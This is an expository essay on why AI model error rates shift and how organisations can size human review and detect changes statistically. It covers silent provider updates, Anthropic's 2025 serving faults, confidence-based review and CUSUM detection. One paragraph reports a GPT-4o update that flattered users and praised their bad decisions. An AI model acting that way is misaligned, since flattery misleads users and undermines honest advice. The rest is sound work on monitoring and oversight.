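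Ordinary variation between runs makes anecdotes about changes in a model hard to interpret. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but two runs of an unchanged model could differ in the same way.

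*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which looks for shifts in the probabilities that language models assign to tokens, the small pieces of text they produce. Some services report these probabilities. The researchers requested a single token from each of 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 models from 7 of the 10 providers. If they monitored every model for the full four months, that is about one suspected change per model every 20 months.

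Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customters might expect providers to serve as published. When the researchers asked two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, both said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities may leave every answer the same, so the number of changes doesn't show how often error rates changed.

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that when a company must document its tools, the version listed in its compliance documents may not be the one the provider is running.

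Providers can also be slow to notice their own faults. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on 5 August and misrouted 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers intended for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two faults began around 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler bug, interfered with the choice of the next token.

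These shares are averages over all customers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's system also tended to send a person's later requests to the same server. Some people therefore got a run of degraded answers while most Claude Code users got none, so error rates could have differed greatly between two people using the same model on the same afternoon.

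Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints, and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also didn't immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. It began to roll out a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared.

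OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update more quickly in April 2025. It finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users had shared examples of the model flattering them and praising bad decisions. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for flattery, and OpenAI relied on the test and trial results. The update reached ChatGPT's users generally, so no affected share can be compared with Anthropic's 16%. OpenAI didn't publish an error rate for the episode either, and its release tests couldn't have provided one because they didn't measure flattery.

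### One model, different work

A system's error rate can differ more between two kinds of work than between two versions of the system. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. On METR's original set, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 27 minutes and 50% of the time on tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes.

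The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so two points are enough to draw it. If t is the length of a task in minutes, the success rate is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/289)^0.585).

This gives an error rate of about 9% for five-minute tasks and 37% for two-hour ones. If a team gives the model nine half-hour tasks for every five-hour one, the model's overall error rate is about 24%. If the team comes to trust the model and makes half of the tasks five-hour ones, the rate rises to about 36%, although the model is the same. The pump whose owner moved it to a colder site changed in the same way.

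The exact numbers are uncertain, with METR's 95% interval for the longer time running from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of the tasks are automatically graded software problems, and two tasks of equal length may differ in difficulty for other reasons. But the gap in error rates between short and long tasks is far larger than the few percentage points that usually separate one version from the next.

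Error rates can depend on the type of task as well as on length. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports tests of four models on financial work. One open-weight model scored 92.7% across all the workflows but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which means checking whether two sets of records agree and finding the amount by which they differ. Its error rate on reconciliation was more than nine times its average. The other three models scored between 91.7% and 98.6% on reconciliation, so the task wasn't unusually hard. All four models scored between 92.7% and 96.9% overall, so a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen little difference between them.

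A model can also receive different kinds of input from those on which its developer trained or tested it, which researchers call distribution shift. Hospitals have some of the clearest examples because they eventually learn what happened to each patient. The software company Epic sells American hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time.

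Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, and the figure was 63% (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Some of the gap may come from a different definition of sepsis rather than different patients. Either way, Epic's figure gave the hospital's staff a poor guide to the model's errors on their wards.

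The patients in a single hospital can change too. In a second paper, on 24 American hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the daily share of patients who triggered the sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% around the arrival of Covid-19 in 2020. Many of these patients were sicker than usual, so the extra alerts weren't necessarily errors. But nurses and doctors had more than twice as many alerts per patient to check, even though nobody had updated the model.

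### Why similar accuracy can require different amounts of review

Many organisations send a model's least confident answers to a person instead of checking outputs at a fixed rate. The amount of checking then depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which average accuracy does not measure.

Two hypothetical models each get 73 of 100 cases right, and reviewers get 90% of the cases they see right. The 30 cases in which the first model is least confident include 18 of its 27 errors. If people review those 30, they get 27 right, and 61 of the 70 unreviewed cases are also right, for a total of 88. The second model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, so choosing 30 cases by confidence is no better than choosing them at random, and the total is about 78. To reach 88 with the second model, people would have to review about 88 of the 100 cases.

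Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this effect with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a verdict would go to a clinician. They then applied the threshold to the other half. The combined reliability is

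R = ca + (1 − c)h,

where c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts and h is the accuracy of the reviewers.

GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases without help, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at the target reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its verdicts, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6% reviewed.

These shares look high for a gain of less than four points because Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, as a safety margin, and then required the lower end of the estimate on the second half to be above 76%. If clinicians picked verdicts at random, they would need to review about 48% of them to reach 81% with either system, because each review raises the expected accuracy of a verdict from about 73% to 90%. Using stated confidence to pick verdicts reduced the share they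 had to review for both systems, but by more for Sonnet 5. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

Across all 16 systems, accuracy and this ability to rank verdicts were almost uncorrelated (−0.12), so a buyer can't infer one from the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no available threshold short of full review met the requirement, so people would have had to check everything.

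The figures for a single target are rough. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy, 66.4%, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Yet to reach the target, people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. The nearest threshold that Qwen's confidence values allowed raised its reliability to 87.4%, far above the target, and so required extra reviews. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They also assumed, but did not measure, that reviewers are right 90% of the time. If reviewers do worse on the cases that are hardest for a model, every system needs more review than these figures show, or can't reach the target at all.

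The share of outputs that people check can also vary within a single organisation when it changes its system's settings. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment on public services in which the same confidence threshold sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs to human reviewers, depending on the configuration. The exact range is uncertain because of problems with extracting the confidence scores. Still, a rule such as "a person reviews every output below 80% confidence" doesn't fix the amount of checking, because a new version may produce different confidence scores even if it is just as accurate. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require new runs after any material change to the model, its tools or the kind of cases it handles.

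### How quickly new models take the lead

How often an organisation has to repeat such measurements depends partly on how often it switches models. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead on that index changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The count includes only changes in which model was the most capable, not updates that providers made to products already in use. A hospital that stays with one supplier may see fewer changes, or more if the supplier adjusts its servers, as Anthropic did in August 2025. A company that always moved to the leading model would typically have about seven weeks to learn where each one fails before replacing it.

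## What does a fixed checking rate cost when the failure rate changes?

A company that replaces its model every seven weeks will often check at a rate it worked out for a model it no longer uses. The pump's operator has the same problem if she keeps checking every hour after the seal has worn. The square-root formula gives her loss for a given change in the failure rate.

At the best interval, checking and faults cost the same amount per hour, which we can call A. If λ is then multiplied by k and she leaves the interval alone, checking still costs A, but faults now cost kA, so she pays (1 + k)A. If she recalculated, she would pay 2A√k, because the lowest possible cost grows with the square root of λ. By not recalculating, she multiplies her cost by

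(1 + k)/(2√k).

For the pump, A is 1. The table starts from hourly checks at λ = 0.01.

| New λ per hour | k | Cost per hour at hourly checks | Best interval | Cost per hour at best interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 120 minutes | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 42 minutes | 2.83 | 1.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 5 | 30 minutes | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 19 minutes | 6.32 | 1.74 |
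| 1 | 100 | 101 | 6 minutes | 20 | 5.05 |

If she keeps the same checking rate when the failure rate doubles, she loses only 6% more than she would at the new optimal rate. Multiplying or dividing the failure rate by the same factor k raises her losses by the same percentage, but the amounts differ. She loses an extra 1 per hour by checking too rarely at λ = 0.04, and only an extra 0.25 per hour by checking too often at λ = 0.0025.

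Checking more often can't offset most of the added cost of a worn seal. When λ quadruples, her cost rises from 2 to 5 per hour, and the best interval lowers it only to 4. Replacing the seal returns it to 2.

The last row overstates the penalty because the formula counts new faults in a pump that is already stuck. If every check leaves the pump working, its expected stuck time in an interval is T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. At one fault per hour, hourly checks then cost about 75 per hour and checks at the best interval cost just under 20 per hour, a ratio of about 3.8.

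The penalty for small changes is low because the formula adds up money over a long period. If a regulator instead allowed the pump to be stuck for at most 0.5% of the time, hourly checks would just meet the limit at λ = 0.01. At λ = 0.04, hourly checks would leave the pump stuck for about 2% of the time, and the operator would have to check every 15 minutes to comply. Even a modest change in λ matters under this rule because the longest allowed interval is inversely proportional to λ, not to its square root.

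### A test on supercomputers

Other fields use the same algebra. *An analytic method for sensitivity analysis of complex systems* (2016) traces one version to Ford W. Harris, who used it in 1913 to calculate how much stock a firm should order at a time. Supercomputer centres use another version to decide how often a long calculation should save its work, and researchers can test that version on the centres' failure records.

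A large scientific calculation may run on thousands of processors, and a failure in one of them stops the whole run. The program therefore saves its state at intervals, which engineers call checkpointing, and restarts from the last saved state after a failure. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to redo. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of time lost as approximately C/W + W/(2μ), where C is the time needed to save, W is the interval and μ is the mean time between failures. This is the pump's cost function with λ = 1/μ and d = 1, since each hour of lost work adds one hour to the time lost. The best interval is √(2μC), which J. W. Young published in 1974.

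El-Sayed and Schroeder, in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, tested Young's formula on almost a decade of logs covering 23,600 failures on 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They simulated a program that used a whole machine and set its checkpoint interval using values of μ up to five times too high or too low. On the two systems for which they show results, getting μ wrong by a factor of two raised the wasted time by no more than 5% to 10%. The penalty formula gives 6% for the same error.

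Young assumed that failures arrive independently at a constant rate, but the Los Alamos failures did not. Even so, when El-Sayed and Schroeder searched for the best fixed interval for each machine, the time wasted with that interval was in most cases within 2% of the time wasted with the interval from Young's formula. The low penalty therefore doesn't seem to depend on failures fitting Young's assumption.

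When a supercomputer fails, the calculation stops and somebody logs the failure, but the pump's operator learns of a fault only when she checks. She may therefore misjudge λ by far more than a factor of two before she has any reason to doubt her estimate.

Saving too often can also delay a task more than not saving at all. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) describes simulations that used records of real failures to compare five ways of timing checkpoints. When failures were rare, a badly chosen method increased the average delay to a task by up to 25% compared with no checkpoints. When failures were moderately frequent, a well-chosen method shortened the running time by 10% to 35%. The best method depended on the work and the pattern of failures, and three of the five were each best in some cases.

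### One interval for two regimes

An operator who knows that λ varies might use a single interval for all conditions. The best single interval is the one the square-root formula gives for the average λ, because the loss from faults is proportional to λ.

If a system with the pump's costs spends 90% of its time at λ = 0.01 per hour and 10% at λ = 1 per hour, its average λ is 0.109 per hour. The best single checking interval is then about 0.30 hours (18 minutes), and the cost is about 6.6 per hour. An operator who matched the interval to the current failure rate would check every hour at the lower rate and every six minutes at the higher rate.

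| Regime | Share of time | Cost per hour with one interval | Cost per hour with matched intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 90% | 3.6 | 2 |
| λ = 1 | 10% | 33.6 | 20 |
| Average | | 6.6 | 3.8 |

The 18-minute interval suits neither regime. It is more than three times too short in the good regime and three times too long in the bad one, and the two mistakes contribute about equally to the extra cost. Matching the intervals even takes less work, with an average of 1.9 checks per hour instead of 3.3. (The correction for a pump that is already stuck lowers the 6.6 to about 6.3 and leaves the 3.8 almost unchanged.)

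The saving assumes that the operator knows which regime the system is in and that each regime lasts much longer than the interval between checks. If the bad spells lasted ten minutes each, most would end before her next hourly check, too soon for her to switch rates.

Suppose instead that each bad spell lasts ten hours and is followed by 90 good hours, but she learns of every change late. Each hour of delay at the start of a bad spell adds about 81 to her costs, because her hourly cost is 101 instead of 20. Each hour of delay at the end adds about 8, because she is still checking every six minutes when she no longer needs to. Over the 100 hours, changing the interval without any delay would save her about 280 compared with using the single interval. A delay of three to four hours at each change cancels this saving, and with longer delays she would do better to check every 18 minutes throughout.

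These regimes differ by a factor of 100, which is why one interval does so badly. In general, the cost of the best single interval divided by the cost of matched intervals is

√(average of λ) / (average of √λ).

The ratio is 1 if λ never changes and grows as the values of λ spread out. For the pump that sticks more in cold weather, the single interval costs 2 per hour and matched intervals cost 1.6, so the ratio is 1.25.

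A fixed checking rate adds even less cost when wear is slow. If the pump's λ rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.04 over 3,000 hours, an operator who keeps adjusting her checking interval has an average cost of 3.11 per hour. Checking every 38 minutes throughout raises the average to 3.16, less than 2% more, and keeping the original one-hour interval raises it to only 3.5. A fixed rate is a sensible way to handle this kind of drift, as long as somebody replaces the seal on time.

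Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues take a similar view of computer components that fail most often when new. Evenly spaced checkpoints aren't optimal for these components, because the intervals should lengthen as the failure rate falls. But equal intervals based on the long-run average seem good enough in many cases, although nobody knows how close they are to optimal.

Drift can be more harmful where a decision is harder to reverse. *End-of-Life Inventory Management Problem* (2021) examines a manufacturer that stocks a product while demand for it declines. If the manufacturer assumes that demand will fall in a straight line when it follows a curve, it runs short at first and later holds too much stock, and its costs can rise by more than 30%. This figure is probably a poor guide to inspection, because surplus stock keeps costing money, whereas an unnecessary check only takes time.

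Evidence from the supercomputer logs is mixed on how much operators can save by adjusting to the failure rate. El-Sayed and Schroeder saw the rate spike at times, for example after software upgrades. They tried re-estimating μ after each failure from the average of recent gaps between failures. This did about as well as a fixed interval based on the machine's average over the whole log, and slightly better on the two machines whose rates varied most. The comparison favored the fixed interval, though, because an administrator choosing an interval on the first day couldn't have known that average.

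Bautista-Gomez, Gainaru and colleagues report larger gains in *Reducing Waste in Extreme Scale Systems through Introspective Analysis* (2016). They found periods in the logs of several supercomputers when failures were up to three times as frequent as average. They built a system that uses hardware events to detect when such a period begins and then changes the checkpoint interval. They report that this can cut wasted time by more than 30% in some systems.

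By the ratio above, a 30% saving requires a very uneven failure pattern. Consider a machine with two regimes, where the bad one has three times the average failure rate. Matched intervals save 30% only if the bad regime takes up nearly a third of the time and contains almost all the failures. If it takes up a fifth of the time, the saving is about 9%. So the 30% is plausible for a machine that almost never fails between its bad periods, but I wouldn't expect it elsewhere.

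### Reading a fast signal too slowly

A fixed checking rate can fail much more abruptly with a moving dial than with a pump. Suppose an observer looks at a dial every five seconds, the 2W rate for a 0.1 Hz pointer. A control valve then develops a fault, and the pointer starts to swing at 0.25 Hz, or once every four seconds, while she keeps looking every five.

If the pointer is in the middle and rising at her first look, she finds it at the top of its swing after 5 seconds, in the middle after 10, at the bottom after 15 and back in the middle after 20. The pointer has completed five cycles, but her readings trace only one. This effect, called aliasing, makes the pointer seem to swing slowly at 0.05 Hz, well inside the bandwidth she was told to expect. The false frequency is the difference between the true frequency and her rate of looking, 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 Hz. A pointer swinging at exactly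 0.20 Hz would seem to stand still, because she'd see it at the same point in every cycle.

Aliasing can also mislead the observer whom Senders and colleagues called a check-reader, even though she doesn't need to reconstruct the signal. Suppose the pointer swings between −10 and 10, and the safe limits are −8 and 8. If she first looks an eighth of a cycle after the pointer passes the middle on its way up, her readings are 7.1, 7.1, −7.1 and −7.1, in a repeating sequence. She never sees the pointer outside the limits, although it spends 41% of its time there. If she looked at irregular moments instead, she would see it outside the limits in about four looks out of ten.

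A person reading a real dial has some protection because she can see how fast the pointer moves. In the first example, when she looks at 10 seconds, the pointer passes the middle five times as fast as it would in a 0.05 Hz swing. A data logger that stores one value every five seconds does not record this speed, and neither does an operator who copies numbers from a digital display.

The bandwidth in this example rose by a factor of 2.5. The same increase in the pump's failure rate would bring a penalty of only 11%, so the low penalties from the square-root formula don't apply to signals that someone has to follow over time.

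### Separate outputs: check everything or nothing

A stuck pump stays stuck until someone finds it, so one check can end a fault that would otherwise have lasted for hours. But if a program that reads postcodes makes independent errors, checking one postcode corrects only that postcode.

Suppose each check costs 1 and always catches an error, and each missed error costs 50. With an error rate of p, a checked output costs 1 and an unchecked one costs 50p on average, so the two are equal at p = 1/50, or 2%. If the error rate is known, it is best to check every output when the rate is above 2% and none when it is below.

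Checking some of the outputs at random is never better than both extremes. If the share checked is s, the average cost per output is

s + 50p(1 − s).

This is a straight line in s, so it is lowest at s = 0 or s = 1. The table gives the cost per 1,000 outputs before and after an update that raises the error rate from 1% to 4%.

| Share checked | Error rate 1% | Error rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 2,000 |
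| 20% | 600 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 750 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Before the update, the cheapest policy is to check nothing, and afterwards it is to check everything. A firm that doesn't change its policy pays twice as much as it needs to.

The reversal matters less near the threshold. If the error rate rises from 1.9% to 2.1%, the best policy changes from checking nothing to checking everything, but continuing to check nothing costs the firm only 5% more. The potential loss is larger further from the threshold, especially for a firm that checks too little. Checking everything can waste at most 1 per output, while checking nothing can waste up to 49 if every output is wrong.

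Because the policy switches at a single threshold, a misleading average can do more harm here than with the pump. If an update improves the average but makes one customer's answers worse, that customer may stop checking altogether instead of checking a little less often.

The threshold also depends on the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch only 80%, a check prevents an average loss of 40p instead of 50p, and the threshold rises to 2.5%.

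Many organisations check only some of their outputs, and the calculation allows for several good reasons to do so. One is that outputs differ in risk. If a missed error costs as much as ten checks, the threshold is a 10% failure rate. The open-weight model that did so badly at reconciling financial records had an overall failure rate of 7.3%, but its rate on reconciliation was far above the threshold. A firm that looked only at the average would check nothing, but it should check every reconciliation. The all-or-nothing rule then applies to each kind of work separately, and the total share checked falls between none and all.

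Limited staffing is another reason. The rule treats the cost of a check as constant, so it allows a firm to go from checking nothing to checking everything overnight. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that a team of fraud investigators or radiologists can handle only so many cases per hour, and that each case sent to them delays the ones behind it. They model an automated system whose reliability switches at random between regimes and which sends its riskier cases to such a team. When reliability drops, more cases need a human decision, so the queue grows just when delays do the most harm. They find that when workload and unreliability are together too high, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

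A firm might produce 1,000 outputs a day and have enough reviewers to check 200. At an error rate of 4%, it would like to check all of them, at a total cost of 1,000. If it checks 200 at random, its total cost is 1,800. Extra reviewers would be worth hiring, but they may not arrive before the next update. Wang and Rachev's mathematical model assumes that the manager can always see which regime the system is in, so a real firm would face the same shortage with less warning.

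Partial checking can also reveal that the error rate has changed. A firm that checks nothing at 1% cannot see the rise to 4% in its own records, and may go on paying 2,000 per 1,000 outputs until customers complain. Checking a random 5% of outputs costs 25 more per 1,000 than checking nothing while the error rate is 1%. If the rate rises to 4% unnoticed, checking nothing costs 1,000 more per 1,000 outputs than checking everything, which is 40 times the extra 25 for partial checking.

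## How many checks does it take to detect a change in reliability?

A firm that checks a few of its outputs at random will eventually notice that the error rate has risen, but it may take a long time. The right amount of checking depends on the error rate, which the firm learns by checking. If its system has been reliable for a year, the firm has good reason to check little, so it collects little evidence when the system gets worse.

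Developers of machine-learning systems face the same circularity. They call the correct answer for a case its label, and a check is one way to get a label. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that tracking the error rate shows a drop in performance directly but requires labels.

Suppose a firm produces 1,000 outputs a day and checks a random 50. At an error rate of 1% it finds an error about every second day, and at 4% it finds about two a day. But by chance, it still finds two or more errors on 9% of days at the 1% rate, and none on 13% of days at the 4% rate. One day's results are therefore weak evidence of a change in the error rate, and the firm needs a way to combine results from many days.

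The checks also have to be random. If reviewers see only a model's least confident answers, errors can increase among the confident ones without anyone noticing.

### Adding up the evidence

Factories faced this problem long before software firms did. With Walter Shewhart's control charts, an inspector raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside set limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this method ignores all earlier measurements and can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements instead. His rule is known as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

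To watch for a rise from 1% to 4%, the firm would use it as follows.

1. Score each check by the natural logarithm of the probability of its result at 4% divided by its probability at 1%. An error scores ln(0.04/0.01) = 1.386, and a correct output scores ln(0.96/0.99) = −0.031.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Signal a change when the total reaches a threshold, here ln(10,000) = 9.21.

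About 45 correct outputs cancel one error. At an error rate of 1%, the total falls by an average of 0.017 per check, so it keeps returning to zero. At 4%, it rises by an average of 0.026 per check towards the threshold. Ten errors in 160 checks would trigger the signal, and so would 14 in 345.

The reset stops a good record from hiding a later problem. After a year at a 1% error rate, with 50 checks a day, a total without the reset would stand at about −300. If the rate then rose to 4%, the firm would need another 11,700 checks to get the total back to zero.

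Page wanted a rule that was easy to use, and he did not prove that his was the best. The mathematician Gary Lorden later supplied much of the theory. Much of his early work on the subject grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024). In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) compared rules that give false alarms equally often, judging each by its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible run of earlier results. For CUSUM, that moment is when the total is at zero. Lorden showed that no rule does appreciably better than CUSUM by this standard when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal.

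### How long detection takes

The average detection delay, counted in checks, follows from two quantities. One is γ, the average number of checks between false alarms that the firm will tolerate. The other is D, the average score per check after the change, which measures how much information each check gives. If the error rate rises from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

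and, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives it, the delay is approximately

ln(γ)/D.

The total must reach ln(γ), and each check adds D to it. The table uses a starting error rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of one per 10,000 checks.

| New error rate | Information per check | Checks needed | Outputs produced, if the firm checks 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
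| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 47,000 |
| 4% | 0.0259 | 355 | 7,100 |
| 10% | 0.1445 | 64 | 1,300 |

The firm with 50 checks a day would need a week to detect a rise to 4% and 47 days to detect a rise to 2%. The longer period is close to the seven weeks that a leading AI model typically keeps its lead, so a firm that always switched to the best model might replace its current one just as it had enough checks to detect the smaller rise.

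The firm's tolerance for false alarms matters much less than the size of the change. Lowering the limit from one false alarm per 10,000 checks to one per 100,000 means detection takes only 25% more checks.

The pump's operator loses less by checking less often, because a stuck pump stays stuck. She learns nearly as much from one look after two hours as from two looks an hour apart. If she allows one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the same formula gives about 370 hours to detect a rise in her pump's failure rate from 0.01 to 0.04, and checking half as often adds only about 8 hours. With separate outputs, skipping a check loses the evidence in that output, so halving the checks doubles the delay.

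The formula overestimates how many checks are needed. Setting the threshold at ln(γ) guarantees an average of at least γ checks between false alarms, but for a rise to 4%, with γ at 10,000, the actual average is nearly a million. By direct calculation, the firm could lower the threshold to about 4.7, have one false alarm per 10,000 checks on average, and detect the change after about 163 checks instead of 355. The formula becomes more accurate as false alarms get rarer. Veeravalli and Banerjee found the same tendency when they simulated a related rule. When 12% of runs ended in a false alarm, their formula predicted a delay of 10.3 observations, and the simulated delay was 6.9. When about six runs in a million ended in a false alarm, the predicted delay was 30.2 and the simulated delay was 27.6.

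The calculation also assumes that the firm knows the new error rate in advance, so it understates the number of checks needed when the firm guesses wrong. If the firm tunes its scores for a rise to 4% and the rate rises only to 2%, the total drifts slightly downwards on average and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of errors. Detection then takes roughly 3,500 checks instead of 2,350. If the firm tunes its scores for 2% and the rate rises to 4%, detection takes about 510 checks instead of 355.

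*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) handles this by designing CUSUM for the least favorable case, though the resulting rule is usually slower than one built for the true rates. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) extends the idea to rules that also skip some observations. For an error rate, the least favorable case is the smallest rise the firm cares about, so the firm would tune its CUSUM scores to that rise.

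Detection also takes longer when reviewers miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% looks to the firm like a rise from 0.8% to 3.2%, which takes about 446 checks to detect.

### How much to check when reliability changes

A firm can use these delays to work out what share of outputs to check. As before, a check costs 1 and a missed error costs 50. The system runs at a 1% error rate for M outputs, and then the rate jumps to 4%. The firm checks a random share f until CUSUM signals a change, then checks every output until somebody repairs the system, which brings the rate back to 1%.

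While the error rate is 1%, each check costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 0.5, so the firm wastes 0.5 per check. Over M outputs, it makes fM checks and wastes 0.5fM.

After the jump, the firm needs 355 checks to notice, and in that time it produces 355/f outputs. At 4%, an unchecked output costs 2 on average, which is 1 more than checking it would. The delay therefore costs about 355/f. (This slightly overstates the loss, since the firm did check 355 of those outputs.) The cost per change is roughly

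0.5fM + 355/f.

A larger share raises the first term and lowers the second. The minimum is at

f = √(710/M).

The next table compares this share with a fixed share of 5%.

| Outputs between changes (M) | Best share to check | Outputs before the signal | Cost per change at best share | Cost per change at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27% | 1,330 | 2,660 | 7,350 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 4,210 | 8,430 | 9,600 |
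| 1,000,000 | 3% | 13,300 | 26,600 | 32,100 |

The error rate is 1% before the change and 4% after it in every row, yet the best share varies tenfold. The right checking rate depends on how often reliability changes as well as on its level, so an operator who knows only that a system is 99% reliable doesn't have enough information to choose one.

The formula has the same structure as the square-root formula for the pump, with changes in the error rate in the place of faults.

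The firm does not need to know how large the next change will be. With M at 100,000, the best share is 8.4% for a rise to 3% or 4%, 7.1% for a rise to 10%, and 6.2% for a rise to 20%. A larger rise does more damage per output, but the firm detects it sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel. The firm loses nothing by missing a rise to 2%, which takes the longest to detect in the earlier table, because 2% is the break-even rate. These figures assume that the firm has tuned its scores to the right new rate.

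It is harder to learn how often changes come, because a firm may see only a few in a year. The square root reduces the effect of mistakes here too, so a firm whose guess at M is wrong by a factor of four pays only 25% more than it has to.

Knowing M does little to speed up detection itself. Veeravalli and Banerjee give a formula for the detection delay when the observer knows the probability ρ that a change will come at any given step. The formula adds |ln(1 − ρ)| to the information from each observation. With one change per 100,000 outputs and 8.4% of outputs checked, ρ is about 1 in 8,400 per check, which adds less than half a percent to D.

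The formula for f leaves out the cost of false alarms. If false alarms occur once per 10,000 checks, a firm that checks 8.4% of outputs would have one every 119,000 outputs, almost as often as a real change. If the firm then checked 1,000 extra outputs before deciding that nothing was wrong, it would waste at most 500, which is small compared with 8,430. A false alarm could cost far more than the calculation allows for if the firm responded by withdrawing the model. With the lower threshold, which needs only 163 checks, the best share of outputs to check falls to about 6% for M = 100,000 and 18% for M = 10,000.

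An older factory plan requires no estimates of these quantities. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes H. F. Dodge's plan, in which inspectors examined every unit until they found a set number in a row without a defect. They then examined only a fraction of units until they found a defect, at which point they went back to examining every unit. With a required run of 100 good units and a fraction of 5%, an inspector would examine about 13% of units at a defect rate of 1% and about 76% at 4%. The drawback is that at 1%, nearly every return to full inspection is triggered by chance rather than by a rise in the defect rate.

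### Watching deployed models with few labels

In many uses of machine learning, a firm can't check a model's answer whenever it wants, because the true answer may arrive months later, when a borrower defaults, or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that people therefore commonly watch for changes in the model's inputs, which are available immediately. But a change in inputs doesn't show what happens to the error rate. The same is true of a change in the mix of answers a model gives, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026).

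The size of a change in a model's inputs can be a misleading guide to the change in its error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, used American Community Survey data to test a model trained on Californians to predict income. The inputs from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. But the error rate, which was 17.1% in California, fell to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

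Cao uses the inputs only to decide when to request labels. In normal times the monitor requests almost none. When the inputs look unusual, it requests every label, and it raises an alarm only if those labels show that the error rate has passed a set limit.

The mathematical result concerns monitors that lack this help and decide when to buy labels from earlier labels alone. Even with every label, detection takes about ln(A)/h cases, where A sets how rare false alarms must be and h is the information per label about whether the error rate has passed the limit. If the monitor buys labels at a rate b in normal times, Cao proves that the worst-case delay is at least about

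ln(A)/h + 1/b.

The second term is the wait for the next label. A monitor that collects one label per 100 cases can go 99 cases after a change without any new evidence.

For a limit of 1%, a rise to 4% and one check in 20 outputs, the bound would be 355 + 20 = 375 outputs, far below the 7,100 in the earlier table. The bound is lower because b limits labels only while the system is safe, so a monitor may start checking every output once the results suggest a change, whereas the firm in the table keeps checking one output in 20 until it gets a signal.

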